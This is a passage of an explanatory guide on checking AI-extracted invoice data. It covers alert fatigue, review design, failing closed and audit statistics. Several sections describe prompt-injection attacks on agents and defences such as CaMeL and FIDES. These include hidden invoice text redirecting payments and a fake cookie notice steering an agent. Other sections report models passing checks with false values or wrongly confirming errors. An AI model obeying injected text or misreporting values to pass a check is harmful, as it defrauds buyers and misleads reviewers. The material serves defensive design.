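In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all handled the order. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and most other accounts draw on it.

The boy, Pablo Garcia, was in hospital for a colonoscopy and took one tablet of Septra twice a day. Jenny Lucca, the doctor on duty, reopened his order after the pharmacist texted her. According to an extract from the book on the blog Isegoria, she typed "160" into the dose box and clicked "Accept", believing she had ordered the usual 160-milligram tablet.

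The field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which EyeWorld describes as the default for children weighing less than 40 kilograms. The software therefore multiplied 160 milligrams by the boy's weight. One tablet contains 160 milligrams, so the number of tablets equalled his weight in kilograms.

The order then got past every safeguard:

1. **The doctor.** A pop-up alert warned of the overdose, and Lucca dismissed it. She was used to alerts. As *The Doctor*, a chapter of The Digital Doctor, describes, even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours triggered one.
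2. **The pharmacist.** Benjamin Chan had to approve every medication order for the children's wards, according to *The Pharmacist*, another chapter of The Digital Doctor. He had just asked Lucca to change this one, so he had some reason to expect it to be right.
3. **The robot.** A packing robot collected 38½ tablets. An extract on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type quotes Chan explaining that the hospital had removed a pharmacy step for orders that went to the robot.
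4. **The nurse.** Brooke Levitt thought the dose seemed high. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead. As GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts, the scan confirmed the dose, and she wondered if the boy was part of a research programme.

The boy had a seizure but recovered. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists causes the investigation found, including a complicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, alert fatigue and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning the computer.

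*Alert fatigue* is the habit of dismissing warnings because most of them don't matter. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, reports that doctors override up to 95% of computerised alerts and that fatigue is the main reason. Many of those overrides are probably correct, which is how the habit forms. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once also had alert fatigue.

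Another AHRQ PSNet page summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions for which doctors had overridden alerts. These prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and many overdoses reached patients. The investigators used the results to remove some useless alerts. A buyer can likewise count how often each warning leads to a correction, and change or remove those that almost never do.

The case also shows why several people checking in sequence may catch fewer errors than their number suggests. Each had a reason to trust the previous step. Levitt's barcode scan compared the tablets with the order, which was wrong, so the scan was less independent than it looked.

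### Designing the review

None of the studies above tested a complete review process for invoices, so the evidence for individual choices is uneven:

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reviewer types critical values before seeing the model's | Good, from double entry and cognitive forcing, though not on invoices |
| Corrected values go through the checks again | Indirect, because Barchard and colleagues saw people add new errors |
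| The page appears beside the value | Indirect, from research on explanations |
| The buyer limits the queue | Indirect, from alert fatigue |
| Different people judge and correct values | Beck and colleagues propose it but did not test it |
| The screen states why the software held the invoice | Reasoning only |
| The buyer plants known errors | Reasoning only for invoices |
| Two people handle changes to payment details | Reasoning only |

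*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations often increased people's over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when they made checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. Showing reviewers a picture of the relevant part of the invoice should make checking easier, but a paragraph justifying the model's answer probably won't.

The image of the source document should show the reviewer the extracted value with its label and the lines around it. If the model has returned the subtotal as the total and the screen shows only "€4,000.00", the number matches and the reviewer can't see the error. Showing the whole block from subtotal to total is safer.

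The review screen should give the specific reason a value failed, such as "Subtotal €4,000.00 plus tax €800.00 is €4,800.00, but the total is €4,000.00", instead of only "Validation failed", so that the reviewer knows where to look. A specific reason can also narrow the reviewer's attention and cause them to miss other errors, so the screen should list every failed check, not only the first. If the reviewer has to type a field's value, the software can hide the model's value until they finish.

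**Planting errors.** Beck and colleagues suggest that future research place deliberately wrong values throughout a task to see whether people notice them. Airport security similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Planting errors in an invoice queue would make them less rare and let the buyer estimate how many the reviewers miss. The planted errors must be in copies of invoices that the payment software can't pay, in case a reviewer approves one.

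When more invoices arrive than reviewers have time to check, the reviewers have to fall behind or rush. The buyer should decide in advance what happens to the excess invoices, and the safe choice is to hold them until a reviewer can check them. If overdue invoices go through automatically, checking will be weakest on the busiest days.

A second reviewer adds little if they approve a change because they can see that a colleague already has. At UCSF, later checks failed partly because people trusted the earlier steps. For a new bank account, one person could compare the request with the supplier's record while the other makes the phone call, and neither would see the other's decision until both had finished.

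**Checking corrections.** A corrected value deserves no more trust than an extracted one. Suppose a reviewer notices that €480,000 is wrong and types €48,000, which is also wrong. The sum check and the supplier's ceiling would both catch the new error, but only if the software runs them again.

The buyer should be just as careful about letting a system learn from reviewers' approvals. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that extracts rules from company guidelines; 28.6% of the rules went to human reviewers. When a reviewer approves a rule unchanged, the system keeps the approval as calibration data for its automatic judge. This could reduce later review work, but if the reviewer approved a wrong rule out of habit, the judge would learn to accept that error. Values that two readers have extracted independently would make safer calibration data. The team did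 something similar for testing, having experts label 300 rules without seeing the judge's answers.

### Attackers who aim at the reviewer

An attacker can exploit tired reviewers by making more work for them. Suppose reviewers normally receive 100 held invoices a day, and an attacker sends 400 more under invented supplier names. At three minutes per invoice, the day's work grows from five hours to 25. A hurried clerk may then approve the invoice with the replaced account without checking it properly.

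A dishonest supplier could cause alert fatigue on purpose by sending months of invoices whose totals are a few cents off, each with a plausible explanation about rounding. Once reviewers have learned to dismiss that warning, the supplier can raise the price and expect them to dismiss the same warning again.

To stop a flood of minor invoices from distracting reviewers from dangerous ones, the software can put unknown senders in a separate queue, group similar invoices so that one decision covers the whole group, and limit how many invoices one sender can add. Changes to bank details should have their own queue and dedicated staff time. To counter slower attacks, the buyer can count how often reviewers override warnings for each supplier and have someone else check any supplier whose warnings they keep dismissing.

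Attackers can also write text to persuade the reviewer. An invoice might carry a note saying that the supplier has merged with another company, that the finance director has approved the new account and that deliveries will stop unless payment arrives today, along with a phone number for questions. Such a note could persuade a reviewer in the same way that scammers' stories led some UK victims to ignore a "no match" warning.

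Text from the invoice could imitate the review software. For example, the words "Account verified" beside an account number might pass for a result of the buyer's own checks. The risk is greater if a model writes a summary for the reviewer, because hidden instructions in the file could change the summary. Using fixed messages from ordinary code instead of a model's summary avoids this. The screen should also keep anything from the document inside a clearly marked frame and show the supplier's phone number on file, so the reviewer doesn't need to take one from the invoice.

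These defences follow from how the attacks work. None of the experiments above included an attacker trying to mislead the reviewer, so reviewers would probably catch fraud less often than the reported catch rates suggest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. It must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

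Awareness alone offers only modest protection. Levitt noticed that the dose looked wrong but gave it anyway. Article 14 largely leaves the provider to choose the practical measures.

It applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI used for certain listed purposes, such as sorting job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the listed purposes.

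A system that only extracts data may be exempt even if it is used for a listed purpose. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and pose no significant risk, and one example in its recitals is turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

The duties for the listed purposes were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

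## Handling failed checks and limiting the harm of a wrong value that passes

A failed check protects nobody if the payment software can still use the value. Each extracted value therefore needs a state, and the downstream system should be able to read only accepted values:

| State | Meaning | May the downstream system use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Held | A check has failed, has not finished or could not run | No |
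| Accepted | Every required check passed, or an authorised person released the value | Yes |
| Rejected | A person or a fixed rule decided that nobody may use the value | No |
| Corrected | Someone replaced the value | Only once the new value has passed the checks |

Software should hold each value until every check has passed, a design engineers call *failing closed*. If it instead accepts each value unless a check reports a failure, which is called *failing open*, a crashed checker lets everything through. The difference can be a single line of code. For example, if the supplier list is offline and the supplier check can't run, the rule "pay if no check failed" releases the invoice, while "pay if every check passed" holds it.

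When the review queue is full, the software should stop taking in new documents and leave the held ones where they are. If one field is held, the software should hold the whole payment, since a correct total is no use if the account is wrong.

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a pipeline for physics papers that verifies which model is running before it starts and stops when the model service is unavailable. If a paper uses a convention with no approved conversion, the pipeline flags the paper for a person.

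If the software crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, simply restarting it pays the supplier twice. Giving each payment a unique number that the payment system accepts only once prevents this.

Failing closed delays some payments, and in medicine it can be dangerous. If the software withholds a patient's allergy until someone reviews it, the empty field may look like "no allergies". The record should show that an entry is awaiting review.

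### What to record

For each value, the software should keep enough information for someone to reconstruct why it was paid, stored or refused. If the model takes the subtotal for the total on the example invoice, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value and state | Total €4,000.00, held |
| Source | Page 1, the line "Subtotal", in a stored copy of the original PDF |
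| Extraction | Model version, prompt version, first attempt |
| Checks | Sum failed, label failed, supplier's ceiling passed, purchase order not yet checked |
| Correction | €4,800.00, typed by a reviewer at 10:42, all checks passed |
| Release | The person or the version of the rule that accepted the value |

Published pipelines differ in how precisely they link extracted values to their sources. Shabih and colleagues store a link to the source paper with the data for each solar cell, so the reader still has to find the number in the paper. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) describes a tool for ultrasound reports that takes a reviewer from each field to the relevant text in the PDF.

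The software should add new entries to the record and never overwrite old ones. If the buyer later discovers that one model version misread Swiss number formats, they can use the record to find every payment that relied on that version.

### Returning the error to the model

Many pipelines respond to a failed check by adding the error message to the conversation and asking the model for a new answer. This works well for formatting errors, because the message identifies what to change and the model can fix it without changing the value.

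*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested a retry loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The prompt included the schema, decoding was unconstrained, and each of three steps allowed up to three retries. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts across the three steps, so it almost always succeeded on the first attempt at each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

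The most common failure was JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences. Removing the fences made only 48.0% of those 681 answers valid. The rest also broke a length or pattern rule, which did not appear in the error message because the parser had already failed on the fences. In these cases, a model that fixes only the reported error fails again. It is better for the program to remove the fences, validate again and return all the remaining errors together, though Verma did not test whether better feedback helps.

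Sending content errors back to the model is riskier, because the model can satisfy the check without rereading the document. Suppose it extracts a subtotal of €4,000, tax of €800 and a total of €4,000, and the software sends back an error saying that subtotal plus tax must equal the total. The model can correct the total to €4,800, but it can also pass the check by wrongly changing the subtotal to €3,200 or the tax to zero.

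Returning a limit to the model can be worse. If the supplier sends a genuine bill for €9,000 and the software replies that the total must be below €7,613, the model can pass the check only by giving a false total.

A rule about format can lead a model to invent part of a value. Verma's schema required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but fails the check. The identifier "building_888_7th_avenue" would pass, but the task included no instruction to add "building". Similarly, a model might add "INV" to an invoice number to satisfy a pattern, and the supplier would not recognise the result.

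Retrying also gives a wrong value more chances to pass by luck. A random account number has about a 1% chance of having valid check digits. With one attempt and three retries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (96/97)⁴, or about 4%. A loop that continues until validation passes would eventually accept a wrong number.

Verma scored only whether answers followed the rules, so the results don't show how often models respond to an error with a false value that passes.

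### Which failures to retry

Published pipelines set different limits on retries. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), which tests models on medical forms, gives each model two chances to produce valid JSON. Shabih and colleagues allow up to three retries, each with the history of earlier errors, and run their physics checks separately afterwards. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show a loop that asks a model for program code up to five times, stopping once the code parses. GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a factorial function in their new programming language.

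The separate physics checks are the best model for invoices, because they keep the limits out of the conversation. A sensible division would be:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The service did not answer | Send the same request again, waiting longer each time |
| Broken JSON or a wrong data type | Repair the format in code if possible, then return all errors, with at most three retries |
| A required field is missing | Retry once, and allow the answer "not in the document" |
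| The value is not in the document, or the amounts don't add up | Extract once more without mentioning the error, then show a reviewer both answers |
| The value exceeds a limit, or the supplier or account is not on file | Hold the value without a retry |

This division follows from what the model can learn from each check, but it has not been tested in any of these pipelines. Whatever the limits, a value that passed on the fourth attempt deserves less trust than one that passed on the first, so the record should include the number of attempts.

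### Separating reading from acting

In the systems described so far, ordinary code decides what happens to each value. Some companies may prefer an AI agent that opens the invoice, looks up the supplier and makes the payment. Hidden instructions in the invoice could then change the agent's actions as well as the extracted values.

The *dual-LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice. The planning model receives neither the invoice nor the second model's answer, which it refers to by a variable name such as "total_1".

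Some tasks require the planner to know the answer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the planner see only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence such as "send the money elsewhere". The system also limits the length of lists, since an attacker could otherwise spell out a message in numbers. No attack succeeded in the paper's three case studies.

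Most invoice fields fit these types. A supplier's name is free text, but the reader can instead choose the supplier's number from the known-entity list. The account number does not need to reach the planner, because the software pays the account on file.

For a fixed task such as paying invoices, ordinary code can replace the planning model, so text in a document cannot add new steps.

### Labels that follow the data

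Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, add *provenance labels*, which record where each value came from. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a complete program before any model reads the untrusted data. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time. On the example invoice, FIDES could work like this:

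1. The planner calls a tool that opens the invoice. The text has the label "untrusted", so the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the reading model for the total. The answer goes into another variable, also untrusted, because anything derived from untrusted data inherits the label.
3. The planner looks up the supplier's account in the buyer's records, which are trusted.
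4. The planner calls the payment tool with that account and the variable that holds the total.
5. Before the tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy.

The policy can set a different rule for each argument, such as requiring a trusted account number but allowing an untrusted amount. This blocks the replaced account even if no one recognises it as false, because an account number taken from the invoice can never have the label the policy requires.

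The protection depends on every operation preserving the labels. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into text, it treated the result as trusted. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. The next attempt therefore starts as if the error message didn't depend on untrusted data, even though it can. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk, but this comes with no formal guarantee.

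Their own agent, Randori, avoids the problem by testing and repairing its program on artificial data, so the error messages cannot contain an attacker's text. It runs the program on real data only afterwards.

### What the protection costs

All three systems have results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Costa and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policies fell for 152 attacks, FIDES without policies for 21, and FIDES with policies for none. (The benchmark itself counted three successes for the last, which Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.)

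The policies also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Model | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 75.0% |

The CaMeL and Randori figures come from Garby and colleagues, who ran the same 16 tasks three times. With so few tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points. The rows also differ in model and policy, so the drop within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

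With its policies on, CaMeL resisted all 588 attacks that ran to completion across two models. Without them, five of 622 succeeded, so most of the protection on these tasks came from separating the two models within CaMeL. The policies reduced task completion far more.

In many of the lost tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the policy refuses the payment. Paying an invoice raises the same problem, because the amount comes from the document. A policy that requires every argument to be trusted would block every invoice, and one that exempts the amount would let the raised price through.

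Randori completes more tasks because its planner can *endorse* untrusted data by declaring in advance that a particular value may reach a sensitive tool. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the share of completed tasks fell by about 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models they tested.

The loss can be larger where an agent has to react to what it sees. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and the adapted version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

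### False values of the right type

None of these designs ensures that the reading model's answer is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the reading model to return an empty summary. The planner then correctly sends an empty message. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false input from the attacks they try to stop.

Endorsement brings the same risk. Of 1,296 attacks on Randori, two succeeded, both in the same test. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, so it made the payment. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL failed the same test in its original evaluation, and that Debenedetti and colleagues considered the attack outside what CaMeL is meant to stop.

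Hidden text can make the reading model return €9,800 as the total, which is a valid number in the right variable. The two-model design confines the harm to a wrong value, but the source match, the sum check and the supplier's ceiling are still needed to catch it.

### The harm a single yes can do

Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes/no answer from an untrusted document, because this limits the document's influence to one bit. An answer chosen from a short list carries only slightly more information. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the argument is sound as a defence against new commands reaching the planner. Their experiments did not use this exemption.

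But the amount of information is a poor predictor of the amount of harm. Suppose the planner pays an invoice whenever the answer to "Has the finance director approved this invoice?" is yes. An attacker who writes "approved by the finance director" on the invoice needs to control only that one bit to get paid. Garby and colleagues add that someone inspecting a particular run cannot tell whether an exempted value was harmless or part of an attack.

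Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the problem, which they call *branch steering*. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as whether a web page shows a cookie notice. A model that reads the screen helps choose the branch. The team put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site, using only steps in the approved plan.

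*Twin Agent* (2026) instead limits how much information the reading agent can pass to the acting agent. In its tests, a tighter limit resulted in fewer successful attacks but also fewer completed tasks. The method offers no formal guarantee, and tightening the limit would not help if a "yes" from the reading agent is enough for an attack to succeed.

The safety of a short answer depends on what each possible answer allows. An answer that can only make the handling stricter is fairly safe. For example, the software can hold an invoice if the reader flags it as mentioning new bank details. A false "yes" wastes a reviewer's time, and a false "no" leaves the other checks in place. An answer that releases money should come from the buyer's own records.

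### Matching the order and the delivery

Comparing the bill with the *purchase order* exposes the raised price, which almost every other check misses. The buyer creates this record when ordering the goods, before the supplier sends a bill, and it lists the agreed quantities and prices.

Suppose the order was for 100 boxes at €40 each, which gives €4,000.00 plus €800.00 tax:

| Case | Total returned | Total on the order | Result |
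|---|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | €480,000 | €4,800.00 | **Caught** |
| Subtotal taken for total | €4,000.00 | €4,800.00 | **Caught** |
| Replaced account | €4,800.00 | €4,800.00 | Passes |
| Raised price | €5,900.00 | €4,800.00 | **Caught** |

The order contains no bank account, so the supplier's record still has to catch the replaced one.

In a *three-way match*, the software also compares the invoice with a record of the goods received. If only 80 boxes arrived, the invoice for 100 matches the order but not the delivery. The buyer owes €3,840 (€3,200 plus €640 tax) until the rest arrives. For services, someone who saw the work has to confirm that it was done.

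The details determine how much fraud gets through:

- **Tolerance.** Buyers often accept small differences to avoid pointless queries. A tolerance of 2% would let this supplier add €96 to each bill, or €2,304 over 24 bills.
- **Amounts already billed.** The software has to subtract earlier invoices from the order. Otherwise, two invoices for the same 100 boxes would both match.
- **Choice of order.** The supplier writes the order number on the invoice and could pick a larger open order. Comparing each line, including the item and unit price, makes this harder.
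- **Part deliveries.** If the software compares only totals and allows part payment, it may accept €4,000.00 as a first instalment. Comparing quantities avoids this.

Ordinary code should do the matching. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on simulated workplace records in which some values had been corrected in one place but left unchanged in another. On questions involving such conflicts, the best score was 36.3% when models received ten records, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.2% with 50. Finding the right messages among thousands is harder than comparing an invoice with one numbered order, but code can make that comparison exactly.

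Matching does not help with bills that have no order, such as those for electricity or urgent repairs. It also fails if an employee who works with the supplier creates a false order or confirms a delivery that never arrived, so different people should place orders, confirm deliveries and approve payments.

### Limiting the loss

Some wrong values will pass every check, so the buyer also has to limit what one of them can cost.

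**Delay.** The software could prepare payments in the afternoon and send them the next day, because a scheduled payment is easy to cancel and a completed bank transfer is often hard to recover. The delay is useful only if someone checks the payments before they go out, so the software should notify the person who ordered the goods of each upcoming payment and its amount. That person may notice a price that is €1,100 too high. At Citigroup, the algorithm sold slowly enough for the trader to cancel most of the mistaken orders.

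**Reversal.** Software that writes a new value to a database can keep the old one so that someone can restore it. The software also has to log which other systems received the new value, because restoring a diagnosis code in the patient's record does little good if the insurer still has the wrong one. Some actions, such as giving a patient a dose of a drug, cannot be reversed, so a person should approve the value first.

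**Spending caps.** The limits in the validation software don't help if an error or an attacker bypasses it. The buyer can ask its bank to enforce a separate daily cap, or keep only a week's payments in the account that the software uses. With the bank's cap, the largest possible loss is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. If the cap is €20,000 and someone checks the bank statement every two days, that is about €40,000.

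The program that reads invoices should have permission to write only to the table of held values. A separate program, which never receives the invoice text, can pay accepted invoices.

If a company does use an agent with several tools, it can permanently withdraw tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that this stops an injected tool call from leaking private data, assuming that each injection makes a single call. If the company withdraws the tools later, an injected instruction can use them first. Withdrawing them also prevents the agent from using them for legitimate work, such as replying to the supplier.

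An approval should also cover one exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval allows the next use of the "send" tool with any content. An injected instruction causes the tool to send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the software blocks the user's own reply. Dongol's proofs concern leaks rather than false payments, but a payment approval could fail in the same way. It should therefore name the supplier, account, amount and invoice, and expire if any of them changes.

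## Testing the checks before and after launch

The escape rate is hard to measure because nobody sees the errors that escape. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, reviewers corrected 1,317 wrong ones and another 512 got through. The buyer's records contain only the corrections, so they would look the same whether no errors had got through or 5,000 had.

The buyer can estimate the missing number in three ways:

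| Method | What the buyer does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Puts known errors into a test copy of the system and counts how many pass | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Random audit | Rechecks a random sample of accepted values | Rare errors, and errors the auditor can't recognise |
| Reconciliation | Compares payments with later evidence, such as supplier statements | Errors that the other side doesn't notice or report |

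### Planting known errors

A tester can change the extracted values or alter the documents. Changing the values can test whether the checks catch honest errors, but not whether they catch fraud. If the tester changes only the extracted total, from €4,800 to €5,900, the source match catches the difference, and the buyer wrongly concludes that the checks would catch an invoice with a raised price. To test for that fraud, the tester has to alter a copy of the invoice so that the subtotal, tax and total all reflect the higher price.

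The test should also cover more than typing errors. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* tested a model on 40 synthetic doctors' letters, each deliberately given a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a missing fact. The typing errors did not affect the model's accuracy, but the contradictions and especially the missing facts reduced it substantially.

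The test should also include correct documents, because a checker that flags nearly everything will find nearly every planted error. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) tested models on 105 sets of company accounts, 62 of them with one planted error each. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95–100% of the correct accounts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a fairer score, the share of errors caught minus the share of matching correct documents wrongly flagged.

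Small details of the test documents can change the result. In Panda's test, the one model that raised no false alarms caught every error when the accounts showed exact figures, but only 79% of errors when they showed rounded figures, as real accounts do.

Panda left out errors in figures that the models never received, because no model could have found them. That is fair when comparing models, but a buyer testing a whole system should include errors of this kind, such as the raised price.

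Some apparent false alarms are real errors that nobody planted. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that a model had flagged even though they didn't contain the planted error, and found a different error in 22. A buyer should therefore review some of the apparent false alarms before loosening a check.

The overall escape rate depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose a tester plants 50 of each of the four errors from the worked invoice, and the checks let through no lost decimal points, five subtotals, one replaced account and 45 raised prices. The escape rate in the test is 51 out of 200, or 26%. If real errors are 68% subtotals, 30% lost decimal points and 1% each of the two frauds, the escape rate for real errors is about 8%. Nobody knows the true share of frauds, so reporting a separate rate for each kind of error is safer.

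### Auditing a random sample

An audit can find errors that nobody thought to plant. The audit sample has to come from all the values the system accepted, including those a reviewer released.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen accepted documents and finds no errors. If 1% of all accepted documents were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any large sample with no errors, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of documents checked.

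For a company that pays 100,000 invoices a year, a bound of 1% still allows 1,000 wrong payments. It also says almost nothing about a fraud that affects one invoice in 10,000:

| Documents audited, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the sample includes a 1-in-10,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
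| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Even if the sample includes the fraud, the auditor needs the supplier's record and the purchase order to recognise it.

The buyer estimates the escape rate from the audit and the number of corrections. If 15 of 300 audited invoices are wrong, about 500 of the 10,000 paid invoices are probably wrong. Reviewers corrected 1,317, so the escape rate is about 500 / (500 + 1,317), or 28%. With only 15 errors in the sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 38%.

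*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of this kind, though of medical answers instead of extracted values. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim in an answer against cardiology guidelines. A stronger model rechecked 300 of the claims the small model had accepted and disputed 11. A clinical expert reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the rest, without knowing either model's verdict.

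The expert found errors in three of the 11 disputed claims (27%) and two of the other 89 (2.2%). Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the original 300 claims gives an overall estimate of 289/300 × 2.2% + 11/300 × 27%, or 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The unweighted rate of five errors in 100 would be too high because it overrepresents disputed claims, which made up only 11 of the 300. A buyer can use the same method to audit a larger share of large or unusual payments without distorting the overall estimate.

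An error rate of 3.2% among the 14,274 claims that the small model accepted implies that about 452 of them were wrong. The model had flagged 606 claims, and human auditors judged only 284 of those to contradict the guidelines. If both counts cover the same round of checking, as they appear to, the model missed about 61% of the errors. Given the uncertainty in the audit, this escape rate could be anywhere from 25% to 77%.

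### Comparing payments with later evidence

Suppliers often send a monthly statement of what they have billed and received. If each of the four cases on the worked invoice had passed every check, the next statement would reveal three of them:

| Case | What the buyer paid | What the supplier's statement shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | €480,000 | €475,200 paid in excess | **Caught** |
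| Subtotal taken for total | €4,000 | €800 still owed | **Caught** |
| Replaced account | €4,800, to the attacker | €4,800 still owed | **Caught** |
| Raised price | €5,900 | Nothing owed | Passes |

The supplier who raised the price billed €5,900 and received €5,900, so its statement agrees with the buyer's records. The statement also has to come through a trusted channel, because a criminal who had access to the supplier's email could alter it to hide a missing payment.

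Evidence of payment errors takes weeks or months to arrive, so recent payments look more accurate than older ones. The buyer should count each error in the month it made the payment, not the month it found the error. When comparing months, it should include only errors found within the same length of time after payment.

### How well language models find planted errors

A language model could do much of the auditing if it found errors reliably, but one did poorly in an early test. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model and scoping review protocol*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare a spreadsheet of extracted data with its ten source documents. The model found two of the 39 errors they had deliberately added.

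The researchers had swapped the contents of two columns and swapped rows, so data appeared under the wrong heading or beside the wrong document. The model missed all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers to confirm that they were correct. A reviewer who saw the page numbers would probably have assumed that the model had checked those pages. The model also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates.

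Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and its task may have been harder because the researchers gave it several documents and a long protocol in a single prompt. Newer tests give much higher figures. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors planted in synthetic discharge summaries and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%. Cancer specialists found 47.8% on average, and Gemma 3 27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%.

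*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a check that is closer to validating an extracted value. A model received one sentence and one rule extracted from it, and decided whether the sentence stated the rule. It found 94.6% of 650 planted errors and 26 of 31 (84%) real extraction errors. The second sample is small, but real errors may well be harder to find than planted ones, so a test with planted errors probably underestimates the share of errors that escape the check.

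False alarms can make a sensitive model impractical. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in financial documents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 52–79% of them, depending on the type of error, while people found 44–61%. But fewer than half of GPT-4o's alarms were correct, compared with more than 80% of people's.

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of the errors in scientific manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Neither model noticed a reversed trend under the ordinary prompt.

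Some companies may want a model to estimate the error rate continuously. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for contracts that uses a second model to do this. The second model agreed with the reference answers 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the model it was checking. A checker that is wrong about a fifth of the time can't measure an error rate of 2%, but its results can help a human auditor decide which values to look at first.

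### Why the layers don't multiply

Under the product rule that Răduță and colleagues propose, three checks that each miss 10% of errors should together miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They specify that the checks must be independent but give no measurements to show that theirs are.

Suppose instead that 5% of errors are invisible to all three checks. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the errors that it could have seen. The share that passes all three is:

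5% + 95% × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

That is about 50 times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check of the same kind would remove part of the 0.01% but none of the 5%.

The raised price is an error of this kind. It passes the sum check, the supplier's ceiling and a second model's reading, and the buyer needs a purchase order to detect it.

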